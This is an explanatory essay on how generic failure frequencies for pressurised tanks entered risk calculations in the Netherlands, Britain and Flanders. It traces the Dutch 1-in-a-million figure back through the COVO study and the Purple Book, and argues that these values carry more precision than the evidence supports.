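# Expert judgement behind generic failure frequencies, and false precision in risk estimates

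## What a generic failure frequency is and how a risk calculation uses it

A generic failure frequency is a standard yearly failure rate that safety analysts assign to a whole class of equipment, such as pressurised storage tanks. They need a standard rate because the accidents that matter most to a chemical plant's neighbours are very rare. A site with five tanks will probably run for its whole life without a major tank failure, so analysts cannot calculate a rate from its own records. They use the standard rate in a quantitative risk assessment (QRA), which combines the frequency of accidents with their consequences to calculate a numerical risk. Governments use the result to decide whether a plant gets its permit and how close to it people may live.

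Engineers measure experience with tanks in vessel-years. One vessel-year is one vessel in service for one year, so 500 tanks over ten years make 5,000 vessel-years. Failure rates can be given in chances per million (cpm), the number of failures per million equipment-years, so 1 cpm is one in a million per year. Such a rate only makes sense as a statement about a great many tanks, because no single tank can be observed for a million years.

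One influential set of rates comes from a Dutch guideline known as the Purple Book, formally titled *Guidelines for quantitative risk assessment* (Uijt de Haag and Ale, 2005). Uijt de Haag and Ale wrote the part on fixed installations for RIVM, the Dutch national institute for public health and the environment. The 2005 edition reissued the 1999 text without changes. Earlier Dutch manuals (the Red, Yellow and Green Books) already explained how to handle probabilities, how gas spreads and what it does to people, but they left gaps where a calculation needed a policy decision or data that science could not yet provide. Representatives of industry, the licensing authorities and central government filled those gaps by discussion, and Uijt de Haag and Ale write that the book's values were "set by consensus".

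The Purple Book's users were plant operators, the consultants who did their calculations, and the authorities who judged the results. European law required operators with large stocks of dangerous substances to submit a safety report, which in the Netherlands included a QRA. The Danish consultant Taylor (2006), in *Hazardous Materials Release and Accident Frequencies for Process Plant*, set out to determine when the Purple Book's data apply and how to modify them when they do not. Standard failure frequencies are still in use. RIVM's later Dutch calculation rules, *Rekenvoorschrift Omgevingsveiligheid Module I* (2020), have a chapter of them, and Norway's civil protection directorate relies on Vysus Group's *Guidelines for quantitative risk assessments of facilities handling hazardous substances* (2026), last revised in August 2026.

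### One tank, three releases

For a single steel tank of pressurised propane, the analyst worries about a loss of containment, which is the escape of a dangerous substance from the equipment that holds it. The tank could leak in many ways, but Uijt de Haag and Ale reduce them to three. They give each one a default frequency, which an analyst must use unless there is a good case for another.

| Release | Default frequency | Average interval for one tank |
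|---|---|---|
| The whole contents at once | 0.5 cpm | 2 million years |
| The whole contents in ten minutes, at a steady rate | 0.5 cpm | 2 million years |
| A continuous leak through a 10 mm hole | 10 cpm | 100,000 years |

The frequencies of the two large releases are halves of one figure. The Purple Book puts the frequency of catastrophic failure, which here means any rupture that empties the tank at once or within ten minutes, at 1 cpm, and traces that figure to surveys of pressure vessels. It splits the figure because the sudden release does not always cause harm furthest away. Analysts in Flanders make the same split, and the handbook of the Vlaamse overheid (the Flemish government) describes the ten-minute release as purely a calculation device, so its frequency does not come from a count of tanks that emptied in ten minutes.

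The default frequencies cover the tank wall and the small instrument pipes attached to it, while larger connected pipes have their own frequencies. The defaults assume that corrosion, fatigue from vibration, operating errors and outside impact play no part. If an analyst cannot exclude operating errors or outside impact, the analyst adds 5 cpm to each of the two large releases, which raises each from 0.5 to 5.5 cpm. If the tank has extra, indisputably effective safeguards, the analyst may use lower frequencies, but the combined frequency of the two releases may never fall below 0.1 cpm. The highest permitted total, 11 cpm, is 110 times the lowest, and the analyst decides where in that range a tank belongs by judging the site.

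### From a frequency to the risk at one house

Dutch law limits individual risk, the yearly probability that an accident at the plant kills an unprotected person at a given place. The current definition, published in the Gemeenteblad (2026), the gazette for Dutch municipal notices, assumes that the person is there continuously and never shelters indoors. Authorities may not allow houses or schools where this risk exceeds one in a million per year, or 1 cpm, according to *Evaluation of the Use of the Prescribed Quantitative Risk Assessment Method* (Uijt de Haag, Gooijer and colleagues, 2013).

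The formula is short:

**Individual risk at a place = the sum, over all releases, of (frequency of the release × probability that the release kills a person at that place)**

Most of the effort goes into estimating the probability of death, which depends on the weather, whether and when the gas ignites, and how much heat, blast or poison reaches a person.

Suppose the tank holds 20 tonnes of propane and a house stands some way to the north-east. If the tank bursts, the Purple Book gives a 0.7 chance that this much propane ignites at once, and a 0.7 chance that immediate ignition produces a fireball. Say the fireball would expose someone outside the house to heat of 20 kilowatts per square metre. Analysts count at most 20 seconds of exposure because they assume people can reach safety by then. The book's curve relating heat to death then gives that person a probability of dying of about 0.54.

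If the gas does not ignite at once, it drifts with the wind. In this example, the wind blows towards the house a tenth of the time, and the cloud ignites when it has spread furthest, following one of the book's two methods. Anyone inside the burning cloud dies. The ten-minute release works in the same way, except that gas escaping at that slower rate has a 0.5 chance of igniting immediately. Suppose also that neither the flames from a 10 mm hole nor the other fires close to the tank reach the house.

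| Course of events | Frequency (cpm) | Chance of this course | Chance of death at the house | Contribution (cpm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank bursts, fireball | 0.5 | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.132 |
| Tank bursts, cloud drifts to the house and burns | 0.5 | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 1 | 0.015 |
| Tank empties in ten minutes, cloud drifts to the house and burns | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 1 | 0.025 |
| Leak through a 10 mm hole | 10 | any | 0 | 0 |
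| **Individual risk** | | | | **0.17** |

The distance and wind are invented, and the other inputs come from the book. The calculated risk is 0.17 in a million per year, about a sixth of the limit, so the house may stay.

Weather matters more when the gas is poisonous, because a narrow plume reaches only what lies downwind. Uijt de Haag and Ale take a pipe rupture, again at 0.5 cpm, that releases 100 kilograms of carbon monoxide a second, and calculate the risk at a point 361 metres away. In Rotterdam weather records, the chance of one particular kind of weather together with a wind towards that point is 0.0368. The chance of death there in those conditions is 0.381. Multiplying the rupture frequency by both chances gives 0.007 cpm, which is one term in the total risk. A full calculation covers at least six weather classes and eight wind directions for every release, so analysts use software.

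### Why the frequency matters so much

Risk is proportional to frequency, so doubling all the frequencies in the propane example doubles the risk at the house. The risk is equally proportional to the probability of ignition, but the frequency can be wrong by a much larger factor. A probability of 0.7 can be too low by a factor of 1.4 at most, because no probability exceeds one, whereas a frequency of half a millionth is far below any upper limit.

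If every probability for the two large releases were set to one, so that either release would certainly kill a person at the house, the risk there would rise sixfold, from 0.17 to 1.0 cpm, which is exactly the limit. If the probabilities were left unchanged but the analyst could not rule out operating errors, the frequency of each large release would rise to 5.5 cpm. The risk would then rise elevenfold to 1.9 cpm, and the house would be in a place where the law allows no houses, even though the tank, the propane and the wind had not changed.

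Errors in the other factors also matter. These factors can be far too high even when they cannot be far too low, and the chance of death changes quickly with distance from a fire. On the Purple Book's curve, 20 seconds at 35 kilowatts per square metre kills about 98 per cent of unprotected people, and 20 seconds at 12.5 kilowatts kills about 7 per cent. An error in the fire model can therefore matter a good deal at the edge of the danger zone, and the Purple Book warns that results may depend strongly on the choice of model. But researchers can check a fire model by burning propane in a field and measuring the heat, while they cannot check a failure frequency by running a million tanks for a year to see whether one bursts.

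For planning, the analyst repeats the sum for every square of a grid on the map, using 25-metre squares for hazards that reach up to about 300 metres. A risk contour joins the places with equal individual risk. The Purple Book specifies contours from one in ten thousand down to one in a hundred million per year, but the one-in-a-million contour determines where houses may be built. A modest change in a failure frequency can move that contour a long way.

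### Counted, modelled and judged rates

A frequency in a table does not show how it was derived. The Red Book, *Methods for determining and processing probabilities* (Schüller, Brinkman and colleagues, 2005), has separate procedures for using failure data, building up a failure from its causes, and using expert opinion.

A counted rate is the number of observed failures divided by the exposure in which they occurred. For loading and unloading ships, the Purple Book reports a rate of 6.7 spills for every 10,000 ships handled, based on records from the harbour of Rotterdam between 1976 and 1988.

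A modelled rate combines the rates of simpler events. The book gives a pump without special protection a catastrophic failure frequency of 100 cpm, and an automatic shut-off system a one in a thousand chance of failing when needed. Multiplying these gives a frequency of 0.1 cpm for a pump rupture that the shut-off system does not stop, even if nobody has ever seen one. The multiplication is the weak point, because it is valid only if whatever broke the pump did not also disable the shut-off system.

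A judged rate is based on expert judgement, meaning a specialist's opinion rather than a direct count. Uijt de Haag and Ale label the frequencies for heat exchangers as expert judgement without qualification. They do the same for tanks at atmospheric pressure, whose rate of catastrophic rupture they *assume* to be ten times that of pressure vessels. One road tanker value, 0.5 cpm for a release through the largest connection, comes with the remark that "the reasoning behind this value is unknown".

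In practice the kinds mix. The Rotterdam count covers spills of every size, but the risk calculation needs separate rates for a leaking loading arm and a broken one. The table gives 6 in 10,000 for a leak and 6 in 100,000 for a break, based on an assumption, shown only in the appendix, that leaks are ten times as common as breaks.

### False precision

False precision means stating a number more exactly, or with more confidence, than the evidence supports. For example, someone might pace out a garden, count about 30 steps, assume each step is 0.76 metres long, and report that the garden is 22.8 metres long. The arithmetic is right, but the measurement is too rough to justify the decimal.

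Pipe failure rates went through much the same process. A 1981 Dutch study put the rupture rate of narrow pipes at 1 in 10 billion per metre per hour, a round power of ten and evidently a rough figure. A year has 8,760 hours, so the same rate per year is 8.8 in 10 million, where the second digit comes only from the conversion. The Purple Book's table of defaults sensibly rounds this to 1 in a million.

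Rounding a failure frequency removes unneeded digits but does not show how uncertain the figure is. Uijt de Haag and Ale acknowledge that accidents to storage tanks are rare and that the failure frequencies therefore have large uncertainties. They explain that these uncertainties play no part in the decision because the legal criterion is a single number, so the calculation must also produce a single number. A tank with a rate somewhere between 0.1 and 10 cpm is entered in the calculation as 1 cpm, and the result is either above or below the criterion.

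The Dutch government later made the calculation more uniform, because a benchmark exercise had shown that consultants using different software got significantly different results for the same case, and those results had legal force. From 2008 the law prescribed one program, and analysts had to follow one detailed manual. Looking back after five years, Uijt de Haag and colleagues found that the calculations had become more uniform and easier to check. They also warned that, with the differences between consultants gone, users may take the result as accurate and forget its uncertainty, although a shift of a few metres in the one-in-a-million contour can make an acceptable situation unacceptable. Consultants who use the same default value can agree even if that value is wrong.

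## How the Dutch pressure-vessel frequencies were made

The Dutch default of 1 cpm for the catastrophic failure of a pressurised storage tank goes back to counts of failed steam vessels. Over about thirty years, nuclear engineers, risk analysts, provincial officials and RIVM staff each took the figure from the group before them, and some changed it. Pasman's (2011) *History of Dutch process equipment failure frequencies and the purple book* traces the Dutch data back through these groups. Uijt de Haag and Ale also named their sources in a commentary to the Purple Book. The biggest change was a division by ten, which the people who made it did not explain.

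### Steam vessels and nuclear reactors

In the 1960s engineers working on nuclear safety wanted to know how often a reactor's pressure vessel might rupture. Reactors were too few and too new to have a useful failure record, so the engineers used industry's long record with other steel pressure vessels, mostly steam vessels.

At the end of the decade Phillips and Warwick published a British survey of such vessels. They found seven catastrophic failures in 100,300 vessel-years, or 70 cpm. They were classifying damage to steam vessels, so "catastrophic" may not mean the same in their survey as in the Purple Book.

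For nuclear use, Phillips and Warwick cut the rate from 70 cpm to 20, which is what two failures would give over the same exposure. The cut depends on a judgement that a reactor vessel, with its higher standards of design and inspection, would have escaped some of the failures seen in the steam vessels. That may well be right, but the survey had only seven failures, so each one that an engineer rules out lowers the rate by 10 cpm, ten times the Dutch default.

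Smith and Warwick added a survey in 1974, and Bush added another in 1975. Uijt de Haag and Ale name these three works as the data behind the Dutch vessel figure. They do not list Smith and Warwick's later survey of 1981, on which British and Flemish analysts relied.

Using steam vessels to predict how often propane tanks rupture takes another judgement, because the differences between them could raise or lower the rate, and boiler failure data don't show the net effect. A steam vessel heats and cools repeatedly, which can crack the steel, and hot water can corrode it. A propane tank stays near air temperature, and propane does not attack steel, so one would expect it to rupture less often. But a boiler usually has an operator nearby and a strict inspection regime, whereas a lorry can hit a propane tank in a yard, and a fire next to the tank can heat it until it bursts.

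### The COVO study and the division by ten

The figure entered Dutch practice through the COVO study, a risk analysis of six industrial installations in the Rotterdam area, published in 1981 and 1982. Its analysts drew on the nuclear surveys and divided by ten, without further explanation, to set the rate of catastrophic rupture at 1 cpm.

Even the arithmetic is hard to reconstruct. Dividing Phillips and Warwick's 70 cpm by ten gives 7 cpm, and dividing their nuclear figure of 20 cpm gives 2, but the analysts arrived at 1. So they either started from a different reading of the surveys or made some other adjustment as well. The analysts' rate is one-seventieth of the original 70 cpm. If the steam vessels had failed at 1 cpm, Phillips and Warwick should have expected about 0.1 failures in their records, but they found seven.

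The conditions the analysts attached to the figure suggest a reason for lowering it. According to Uijt de Haag and Ale, the 1 cpm applies to vessels that stand still, do not vibrate, do not corrode inside or outside, and do not go through cycles of heating and cooling. A typical storage tank fits this description and operates in milder conditions than a boiler, so a lower rate makes sense. It is much less clear why the rate should be ten times lower, rather than three or thirty. To justify a factor of ten, the analysts would have had to show that about nine in ten of the ruptures behind their starting figure came from causes that a storage tank does not face.

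The COVO analysts also gave a range for the rate, from 0.63 to 46 cpm. They chose 1 cpm, which is 1.6 times the lowest value and one forty-sixth of the highest. The geometric mean of the two ends is about 5.4 cpm. The choice matters for the house near the propane tank in the earlier worked example, which passes the legal test only if the tank's catastrophic failure frequency stays below about 5.8 cpm. A large part of the range lies above that. Uijt de Haag and Ale later repeated the 1 cpm in the Purple Book's commentary but left out the range.

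For chlorine vessels the analysts used another method, a fault tree, which is a diagram that traces an accident back to the events that could cause it. Analysts give each event a rate or a probability, then multiply these where several events must happen together and add them where any one would be enough. The tree gave a median of 0.74 cpm, meaning the analysts thought the true rate was as likely to be above this figure as below it.

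This is close to 1 cpm, which lends that figure some support. The support is stronger if the numbers in the tree came from good records of separate causes, because two different methods would then have reached nearly the same answer. If the analysts had to estimate those numbers too, or took some of them from the same surveys, the agreement shows mainly that the same people were consistent. Records of the causes of very rare ruptures are usually as sparse as records of the ruptures themselves, so it would be unwise to rely much on the agreement.

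Critics of the study wanted 3 cpm, which was three times the study's value but still in the lower half of the range. The authorities went on to use 1 cpm instead.

### The provincial manual

The provinces adopted the figure next because they needed uniform risk calculations when granting permits to chemical plants. Their association, the IPO, issued a manual in 1994 whose failure data came largely from the COVO study.

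The manual's main contribution was to split the 1 cpm equally between a sudden release of the whole contents and a slower one. The split was based on the opinion of experts from industry and government, recorded in document KO 37-2. They had a reasonable concern that a slower release can sometimes do harm further away than a sudden one. That justifies including both releases in the calculation, but it doesn't show how often each happens, and an equal split is the obvious choice for people with no evidence either way.

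The slower release also had a different definition in 1994. Analysts had to assume a hole of 50 millimetres, and if the tank would take longer than ten minutes to empty through it, they had to assume a release lasting ten minutes. Uijt de Haag and Ale later replaced this "for simplicity" with a release of the whole contents in ten minutes, whatever the size of the tank. They kept the frequency of 0.5 cpm, although it now applied to a different event. For a very large tank the new release is much more violent, because a hole of 50 millimetres cannot empty the tank in ten minutes.

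Both the COVO study and the 1994 manual included one more release from the tank, a "serious leakage" through a 50 millimetre hole at 10 cpm. It represented the rupture of pipes connected to the tank. Corrections to the manual had already removed it, and Uijt de Haag and Ale also left it out, because pipes have their own frequencies and including it would count the same accident twice.

This is a good reason, and the Purple Book's pipe table gives a rough check on the effect. A pipe between 75 and 150 millimetres wide has a rupture frequency of 0.3 cpm per metre, and analysts must treat any pipe as at least ten metres long, so each one contributes at least 3 cpm. Three pipes of the minimum length therefore restore 9 of the 10 cpm removed from the tank's frequency, while one restores only 3.

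### What the Purple Book built on 1 cpm

Uijt de Haag and Ale copied the vessel data from the provincial manual, except where they noted a change. An analyst in 1999 could therefore find 1 cpm in three official documents and feel reassured, although all three depended on the same decision in the COVO study.

They also based the rates for other equipment on the 1 cpm figure, usually by multiplying or dividing the storage tank rate by a round number.

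| Equipment | How the catastrophic failure frequency relates to the others | Frequency (cpm) |
|---|---|---|
| Pressurised storage tank | From the COVO study, by way of the provincial manual | 1 |
| Gas cylinder | Equal to the storage tank | 1 |
| Process vessel or reactor vessel | Ten times the storage tank | 10 |
| Pressurised road tanker or rail tank wagon | Half the storage tank | 0.5 |
| Single-walled tank at atmospheric pressure | Ten times the pressurised storage tank | 10 |
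| Atmospheric tank with a protective outer shell | A fifth of the single-walled tank | 2 |
| Atmospheric tank with double containment | An eightieth of the single-walled tank | 0.125 |

Catastrophic failure means the same here as before, except that for gas cylinders, road tankers and tank wagons it covers only the sudden release.

Some of the factors have a known rationale. The tenfold increase for process and reactor vessels covers dangers from the chemical process, such as a runaway reaction not foreseen in the plant's own safety study. The figure for gas cylinders can be checked against another study, which reported 0.9 cpm for exploding cylinders. For road tankers, Uijt de Haag and Ale could only guess at the earlier experts' reasoning. Vibration on the road should make fatigue more likely, yet the frequency for a tanker is half that for a stationary tank. They concluded that the experts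 had "apparently assumed" that stronger construction more than made up for the vibration.

The base figure and each factor in this table depend on judgement. If the COVO analysts had followed their critics and chosen a base figure of 3 cpm, the same factors would have given a frequency of 30 cpm for a reactor vessel.

The committee that published the Purple Book reported in its preface that new studies had found different values, "mostly higher", for a number of failure frequencies, and announced a detailed study of the original data sources. In their commentary, Uijt de Haag and Ale cited several reviews that also tended to find higher values for some kinds of equipment. They kept the old figures because an update would first require a long investigation into whether the original data were valid and still applied to current practice.

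There was a case for keeping the existing figure, since replacing one doubtful figure with another is not obviously progress and would have shifted risk contours all over the country. But this left a figure that newer studies had put in question as the default, with the doubts in a preface and an appendix.

### RIVM reviews its own figures

A review of the sources did follow, and Uijt de Haag took part in it. He and two co-authors presented a first version at a conference (Beerens, Uijt de Haag and Post, 2003, *Validity of the use of generic failure frequencies in a QRA*). The journal article, *The use of generic failure frequencies in QRA* (Beerens, Post and Uijt de Haag, 2006), traced the history of the frequencies used in Dutch land-use planning to assess their credibility and validity, and then set out how to revise and update them.

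A historical review can show that a figure rests on old surveys and on adjustments that nobody justified, but a better figure requires a new count of tanks and failures. The proposals for updating the data are therefore at least as important as the review's assessment of the old data.

The journal put the article online in August 2005. Four months later, after a check of whether each guideline in the series needed updating, the Dutch government reissued the Purple Book with the 1999 failure frequencies unchanged.

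The next opportunity came with RIVM's *Handleiding Risicoberekeningen Bevi* (2009), which replaced the Purple Book for fixed installations. It is the manual for risk calculations under the Dutch decree on the safety of people living near hazardous sites. RIVM wrote it because of the benchmark exercise already described, in which the consultants' risk contours could lie hundreds of metres apart.

RIVM used the Purple Book as the basis for the chapters on large chemical sites and kept its vessel frequencies. This was to be expected, because the benchmark gave RIVM no reason to look at the 1 cpm that all the consultants were already supposed to use.

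### The surcharge that was a penalty

The manual did drop one number, the 5 cpm that the Purple Book added to the frequency of each of the two large releases for tanks exposed to operating errors or outside impacts. Anyone reading the table would have taken this figure for an estimate of how often such errors and impacts rupture a tank.

In April 2010 the Adviesraad Gevaarlijke Stoffen, the government's advisory council on dangerous substances, published a critical report on Dutch risk calculations, which it described in the title as a ritual for granting permits. The council had succeeded the committee that published the Purple Book. The responsible state secretary, Joop Atsma, replied in a letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Milieu's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Infrastructuur en Milieu* (2011). He explained that the surcharge was meant as a "penalty" for companies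 without the standard safeguards and was not based on a realistic estimate of the extra risk.

RIVM did not want companies to operate without standard safeguards, so it removed the surcharge from the 2009 manual and required companies to install any missing ones before anyone calculated the risk.

A penalty can be good policy, because it gives a company a reason to put up crash barriers. But this one had the same unit as the risk estimate and went into the same column, so nothing in the calculation separated the two. In the worked example of the propane tank, the penalty alone pushed the calculated risk at the house over the legal limit. Officials and residents would have read the higher number as the danger to the people in the house, when it partly reflected how much the authorities disapproved of the company.

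Atsma's letter describes another failure frequency that was adjusted for something other than how often tanks fail. Burying a tank of LPG (liquefied petroleum gas, mostly propane and butane) prevents a fire from heating it until it bursts. Dutch analysts had accounted for this by lowering the tank's failure frequency, using a factor equal to the probability of a fireball. As a result, a buried LPG tank had a lower failure frequency than a buried tank of non-flammable gas, and the ministry acknowledged that this was hard to justify by the causes of tank failure. RIVM's 2020 calculation rules keep the ordinary 0.5 cpm for the sudden failure of a buried tank with flammable contents, and instead account for burial by removing the fire-heated explosion in the software.

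### Does the default include corrosion, human error and collisions?

A tank's steel may corrode unseen even if the operator paints the tank, inspects it on schedule and puts barriers around it. Dutch experts have disagreed about whether the 1 cpm frequency covers ruptures caused by such corrosion.

The dispute is about what the Purple Book means by its condition that such causes "are excluded". It could mean that the operator has taken the normal precautions, and that 1 cpm covers all the ruptures that still occur. It could also mean that 1 cpm covers only ruptures from other causes. In that case, the risk that a tank ruptures from corrosion despite the precautions is additional, and the table gives no frequency for it.

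The advisory council argued in 2010 that analysts may not simply neglect impacts, corrosion and human error, even at a plant with all the standard safeguards. According to Atsma's letter, RIVM agreed with the principle but said the default frequency already included the contribution of these causes, as part of the risk that remains after normal precautions.

The 2011 letter listed external impacts among the causes already included in the default frequency, but RIVM's 2020 rules exclude external damage, such as a collision with a vehicle or a crane. The site must have crash barriers, speed limits and similar measures, and the analyst then adds nothing to the frequency for such damage. RIVM's explanatory notes to the rules, *Rekenvoorschrift Omgevingsveiligheid Toelichting* (2025), also exclude external damage from the default.

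According to the notes, RIVM replaced the Purple Book's list of excluded causes because standard calculations never added a separate frequency for them. The list gave way to a general condition that the plant has taken sufficient precautions against all foreseen failure mechanisms. Analysts add nothing for corrosion and operating errors, and they still cannot tell whether the default frequency includes them.

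There are decent arguments both for and against the view that the 1 cpm includes failures from causes such as corrosion and operator error. The surveys counted failures in vessels in industrial use, where steel corrodes and operators make mistakes, so a rate based on them initially includes these causes. But the COVO analysts then divided by ten and limited the result to vessels without corrosion, vibration or thermal cycling. The natural reading is that the division removed those causes, or at least most of their contribution. The analysts did not explain what they meant by the division, so it is unclear whether any of that contribution remains in the 1 cpm. RIVM could take one position in 2011 and a partly different one later because no record exists that would contradict either.

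The treatment of runaway reactions has also changed. Uijt de Haag and Ale justified the tenfold higher rate for reactor vessels partly by unforeseen runaway reactions. The 2020 rules exclude runaway reactions from the standard frequencies, and an analyst must in principle add them as separate scenarios. The analyst may leave them out if the plant has adequate measures against them, if they could not kill anyone outside the site, or if none are known for the substances and processes involved.

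The default frequencies assume a good safety management system. RIVM considers the link between management and the frequency of releases too hard to quantify, so it does not lower the frequency for an excellent system or raise it for a poor one. It warns that the standard frequencies give no reliable picture of the real risk at a plant with a poor system. The calculation has no way to account for this, so a badly run plant gets the same risk contour as a well-run plant with the same tanks.

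By contrast, the rules are strict about causes from outside the site, such as crashing aircraft and broken wind turbine blades. Earlier guidance told analysts to include these when their frequency exceeded 10 per cent of the default for catastrophic failure, a threshold of 0.1 cpm for a pressurised tank. Aircraft crashes must now be included if their frequency is "significant", so that the authorities can judge each case. Turbine blades must be included if the tank is within the furthest distance a blade can fly. Including these causes is sensible, but under the earlier guidance analysts had to track contributions as small as 0.1 cpm and add them to a base figure whose makers had given a range of 0.63 to 46 cpm.

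### The values in force

RIVM's 2020 rules give the same three vessel frequencies as the Purple Book: 0.5, 0.5 and 10 cpm. A newer version of the rules took effect in January 2025. RIVM's notes of July 2025 list the substantive changes from the 2020 version, and none concerns these frequencies.

The closest change concerns neighbouring tanks. Where the failure of one LPG tank would probably destroy another beside it, analysts used to model the sudden failure of the larger tank alone. They now add the contents and frequencies of both tanks and model a single release. RIVM tested the effect for two pairs of tanks and found that the one-in-a-million contour moved by less than 10 per cent.

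The notes list the sources RIVM consulted for its descriptions, scenarios and frequencies: the Purple Book, a standard handbook on loss prevention, Taylor's report, the Flemish handbook, British failure data, the benchmark exercise and safety reports from companies. For some equipment RIVM also explains how it chose between them. For wide pipes, for example, it compared four sets of rupture and leak frequencies and decided to stay with the Purple Book. For pressurised storage tanks above ground, it explains only why it defines a tank as pressurised above 0.5 bar of overpressure, which is the threshold in European law on pressure equipment. It gives no derivation of the 1 cpm and doesn't compare it with other countries' values.

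The government acknowledged in Atsma's 2011 letter that the failure frequencies have a long history, that some rest on limited expert judgement, and that their origin is not always fully documented. Atsma also defended the results as reliable and as good a picture of reality as possible, with all their uncertainties. These positions are hard to reconcile for the vessel figure. An estimate of unknown origin may still be the best available, but calling it reliable requires evidence, which should be in the missing documents.

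Atsma promised a protocol for establishing and verifying failure frequencies, and RIVM has since written one. It has separate procedures for changing a scenario and for deriving a frequency, and it sets out starting points and conditions for the statistics. The COVO analysts had no such protocol when they divided by ten, but anyone who proposes a new figure now has documented procedures to follow.

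The newest official account is Uijt de Haag's *Toepassingsgebied, uitgangspunten en beperkingen van het Rekenvoorschrift Omgevingsveiligheid en Safeti-NL* (RIVM, 2026), a note on the method's scope and limits. Uijt de Haag writes that the ministry, research institutes and industry developed the method together in the 1980s and simplified it partly because computers were slow. For example, a storage tank at atmospheric pressure can crack, lose a pipe, overflow through its vents or burn along the rim of its roof, but the calculation represents all of this by the same three releases that it uses for a pressurised tank. One reason is to limit computation, and the other is that there are too few failure data to support a more detailed treatment.

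## How Britain and Flanders drew different frequencies from one survey

Analysts in Britain and Flanders derived different failure frequencies from the same count of failed pressure vessels. The count comes from Smith and Warwick's *A survey of defects in pressure vessels in the UK during the period 1962–1978* (1981), which followed the 1974 survey behind the Dutch figure. Like the earlier surveys, it had a nuclear purpose, but chemical safety analysts soon began using it. British and Flemish officials documented more of their work than the Dutch COVO analysts did, so one can trace most of the steps from 42 cpm to 2 cpm in Britain and to less than 1 cpm in Flanders.

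### What Smith and Warwick counted

The survey covered about 20,000 vessels over some 16 years, or 310,000 vessel-years. The Vlaamse overheid's *Achtergrondinformatie Handboek Faalfrequenties 2009* (2009), a background document to the Flemish handbook of failure frequencies, summarises it. Most of the vessels held steam, but the survey also included chemical reactors, an ammonia storage tank and parts of nuclear plant. A vessel qualified if it had a wall thicker than 9.5 mm, worked at more than about seven times atmospheric pressure, followed a recognised design code and was less than 40 years old. Smith and Warwick left out vessels exposed to flames.

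The survey recorded 229 failures. It classed 216 as potentially dangerous, meaning that the vessel had a defect that needed repair and might have spread dangerously if the vessel had stayed under pressure. It classed the other 13 as catastrophic. Thirteen catastrophic failures in 310,000 vessel-years is a frequency of 42 cpm.

"Catastrophic" had a much broader meaning in this survey than in the Purple Book. It covered any failure that required major repairs or a replacement, whether or not the contents escaped. According to the Vlaamse overheid, only two of the 13 involved serious damage to the vessel and a large release. The other 11 involved serious damage to pipe connections and fittings. A risk calculation that used 42 cpm as the frequency of a burst tank would therefore mostly be counting damage to connections and fittings.

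Cracks accounted for 94 per cent of the failures. Inspectors judged the causes by eye, without a detailed metallurgical examination, and gave no cause for 28 per cent of the cracks. This limited what later analysts could do with the survey, because deciding that a failure is irrelevant to a chlorine tank usually requires knowing why it happened.

Even the totals are a little uncertain in the Flemish document. One of its tables lists 13 catastrophic failures and 57 failures with leakage, but a later passage gives 12 and 76 for the original data, without explaining the difference. This has little effect on the final frequencies because both versions lead to the same two large releases, but it shows how easily a count changes when one organisation summarises another's data.

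The raw rate seems to have been fairly stable. Davenport's follow-up survey of British pressure vessels from 1983 to 1988 gave 51 cpm for all types combined. If Davenport used "catastrophic" as broadly as Smith and Warwick did, the national frequencies differ almost entirely because of what analysts did after counting the failures.

### How Britain got from 42 cpm to 2 cpm

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, advises local authorities on building near hazardous sites. In the early 1980s it set up a Major Hazards Assessment Unit, which needed failure rates for a new risk program called RISKAT. The unit dealt mainly with chlorine plants, so it derived its vessel rates for chlorine tanks at a typical water treatment works. HSE's *Failure Rate and Event Data for use within Risk Assessments* (2012) traces these rates to an internal discussion called the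 Chlorine Siting Policy Colloquium. Pape's 1985 paper on component failure rates from that colloquium is still confidential.

The steps are known mainly from Nussey's *Failure frequencies for major failures of high pressure storage vessels at COMAH sites* (2006), a comparison of British and Dutch data. Two inspectors made separate judgements. One dropped the failures in the survey that seemed irrelevant to chlorine tanks, which cut the rate from 42 to 20 cpm, equivalent to keeping about six of the 13 failures. The rate was then divided by ten to reflect the high standards of chlorine vessels, and a panel reviewed the result. The final value of 2 cpm consists of 1 cpm for defects in the vessel and 1 cpm for outside events.

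These steps do not fully explain the final figure. A tenth of 20 cpm is 2 cpm, but defects contribute only 1 cpm to the total. Something else must have halved the figure, perhaps the other inspector's estimate or a decision by the panel.

This was still a better use of judgement than the COVO analysts' in the Netherlands. Two people looked at the evidence, others checked their work, and somebody wrote down a reason for dividing by ten. But the size of the factor was no better supported than in the Netherlands, and dividing by four would have given 5 cpm instead of 2.

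The share for outside events is easier to work with because HSE lists the causes it covers, including vehicle impacts, aircraft, falling crane loads, floods and debris from neighbouring plant. HSE also tells assessors to adjust the rate if a site is known to be worse than usual, so an inspector who finds a busy road beside a tank can see which part of the 2 cpm to raise. Dutch analysts cannot do this because it is unclear which causes their 1 cpm includes.

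In November 1981 the Safety and Reliability Directorate, part of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, drafted a study of the risks of storing and using chlorine at a water treatment plant. It used a different method, a fault tree, which gave 41 cpm for catastrophic failure of the chlorine vessel, twenty times the value HSE adopted. HSE set the result aside and wrote in its data document that the study's failure rates "are thought to be over conservative", meaning too high.

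The study's estimates may well have been too cautious, since analysts who build a fault tree often choose a cautious value for each event, and the caution accumulates as they multiply. But the study was about exactly the kind of plant HSE wanted a number for, and HSE gave no grounds for its remark. The Dutch fault tree for chlorine vessels had agreed with the preferred figure, while the British one gave a figure far above HSE's. A fault tree's agreement with a preferred figure is very weak evidence if analysts would have discarded the tree for disagreeing.

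For smaller leaks, the inspectors again used judgement to divide the failures among standard hole sizes. They arrived at 5 cpm for a 50 mm hole, 5 cpm for 25 mm, 10 cpm for 13 mm and 40 cpm for 6 mm. The pattern is plausible, because small holes are surely more common than large ones, but the survey suggests a much higher rate for the large ones. After a consultancy removed the pipe failures, 19 leaks with holes of 25 mm or more remained, which is 61 cpm, compared with HSE's combined 10 cpm for 25 mm and 50 mm holes.

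### From chlorine to everything else

HSE later applied the chlorine value to other pressure vessels. The 2012 document says that the rates do not apply to all types of vessel but are a good starting point. It gives three rates for catastrophic failure: 2 cpm (lower), 4 cpm (median) and 6 cpm (upper). Assessors should normally use 2 cpm, provided the vessel meets the British design standard or an equivalent and the site complies well with health and safety law. This is the lowest value in HSE's range, and the Dutch default is similarly near the bottom of the COVO range.

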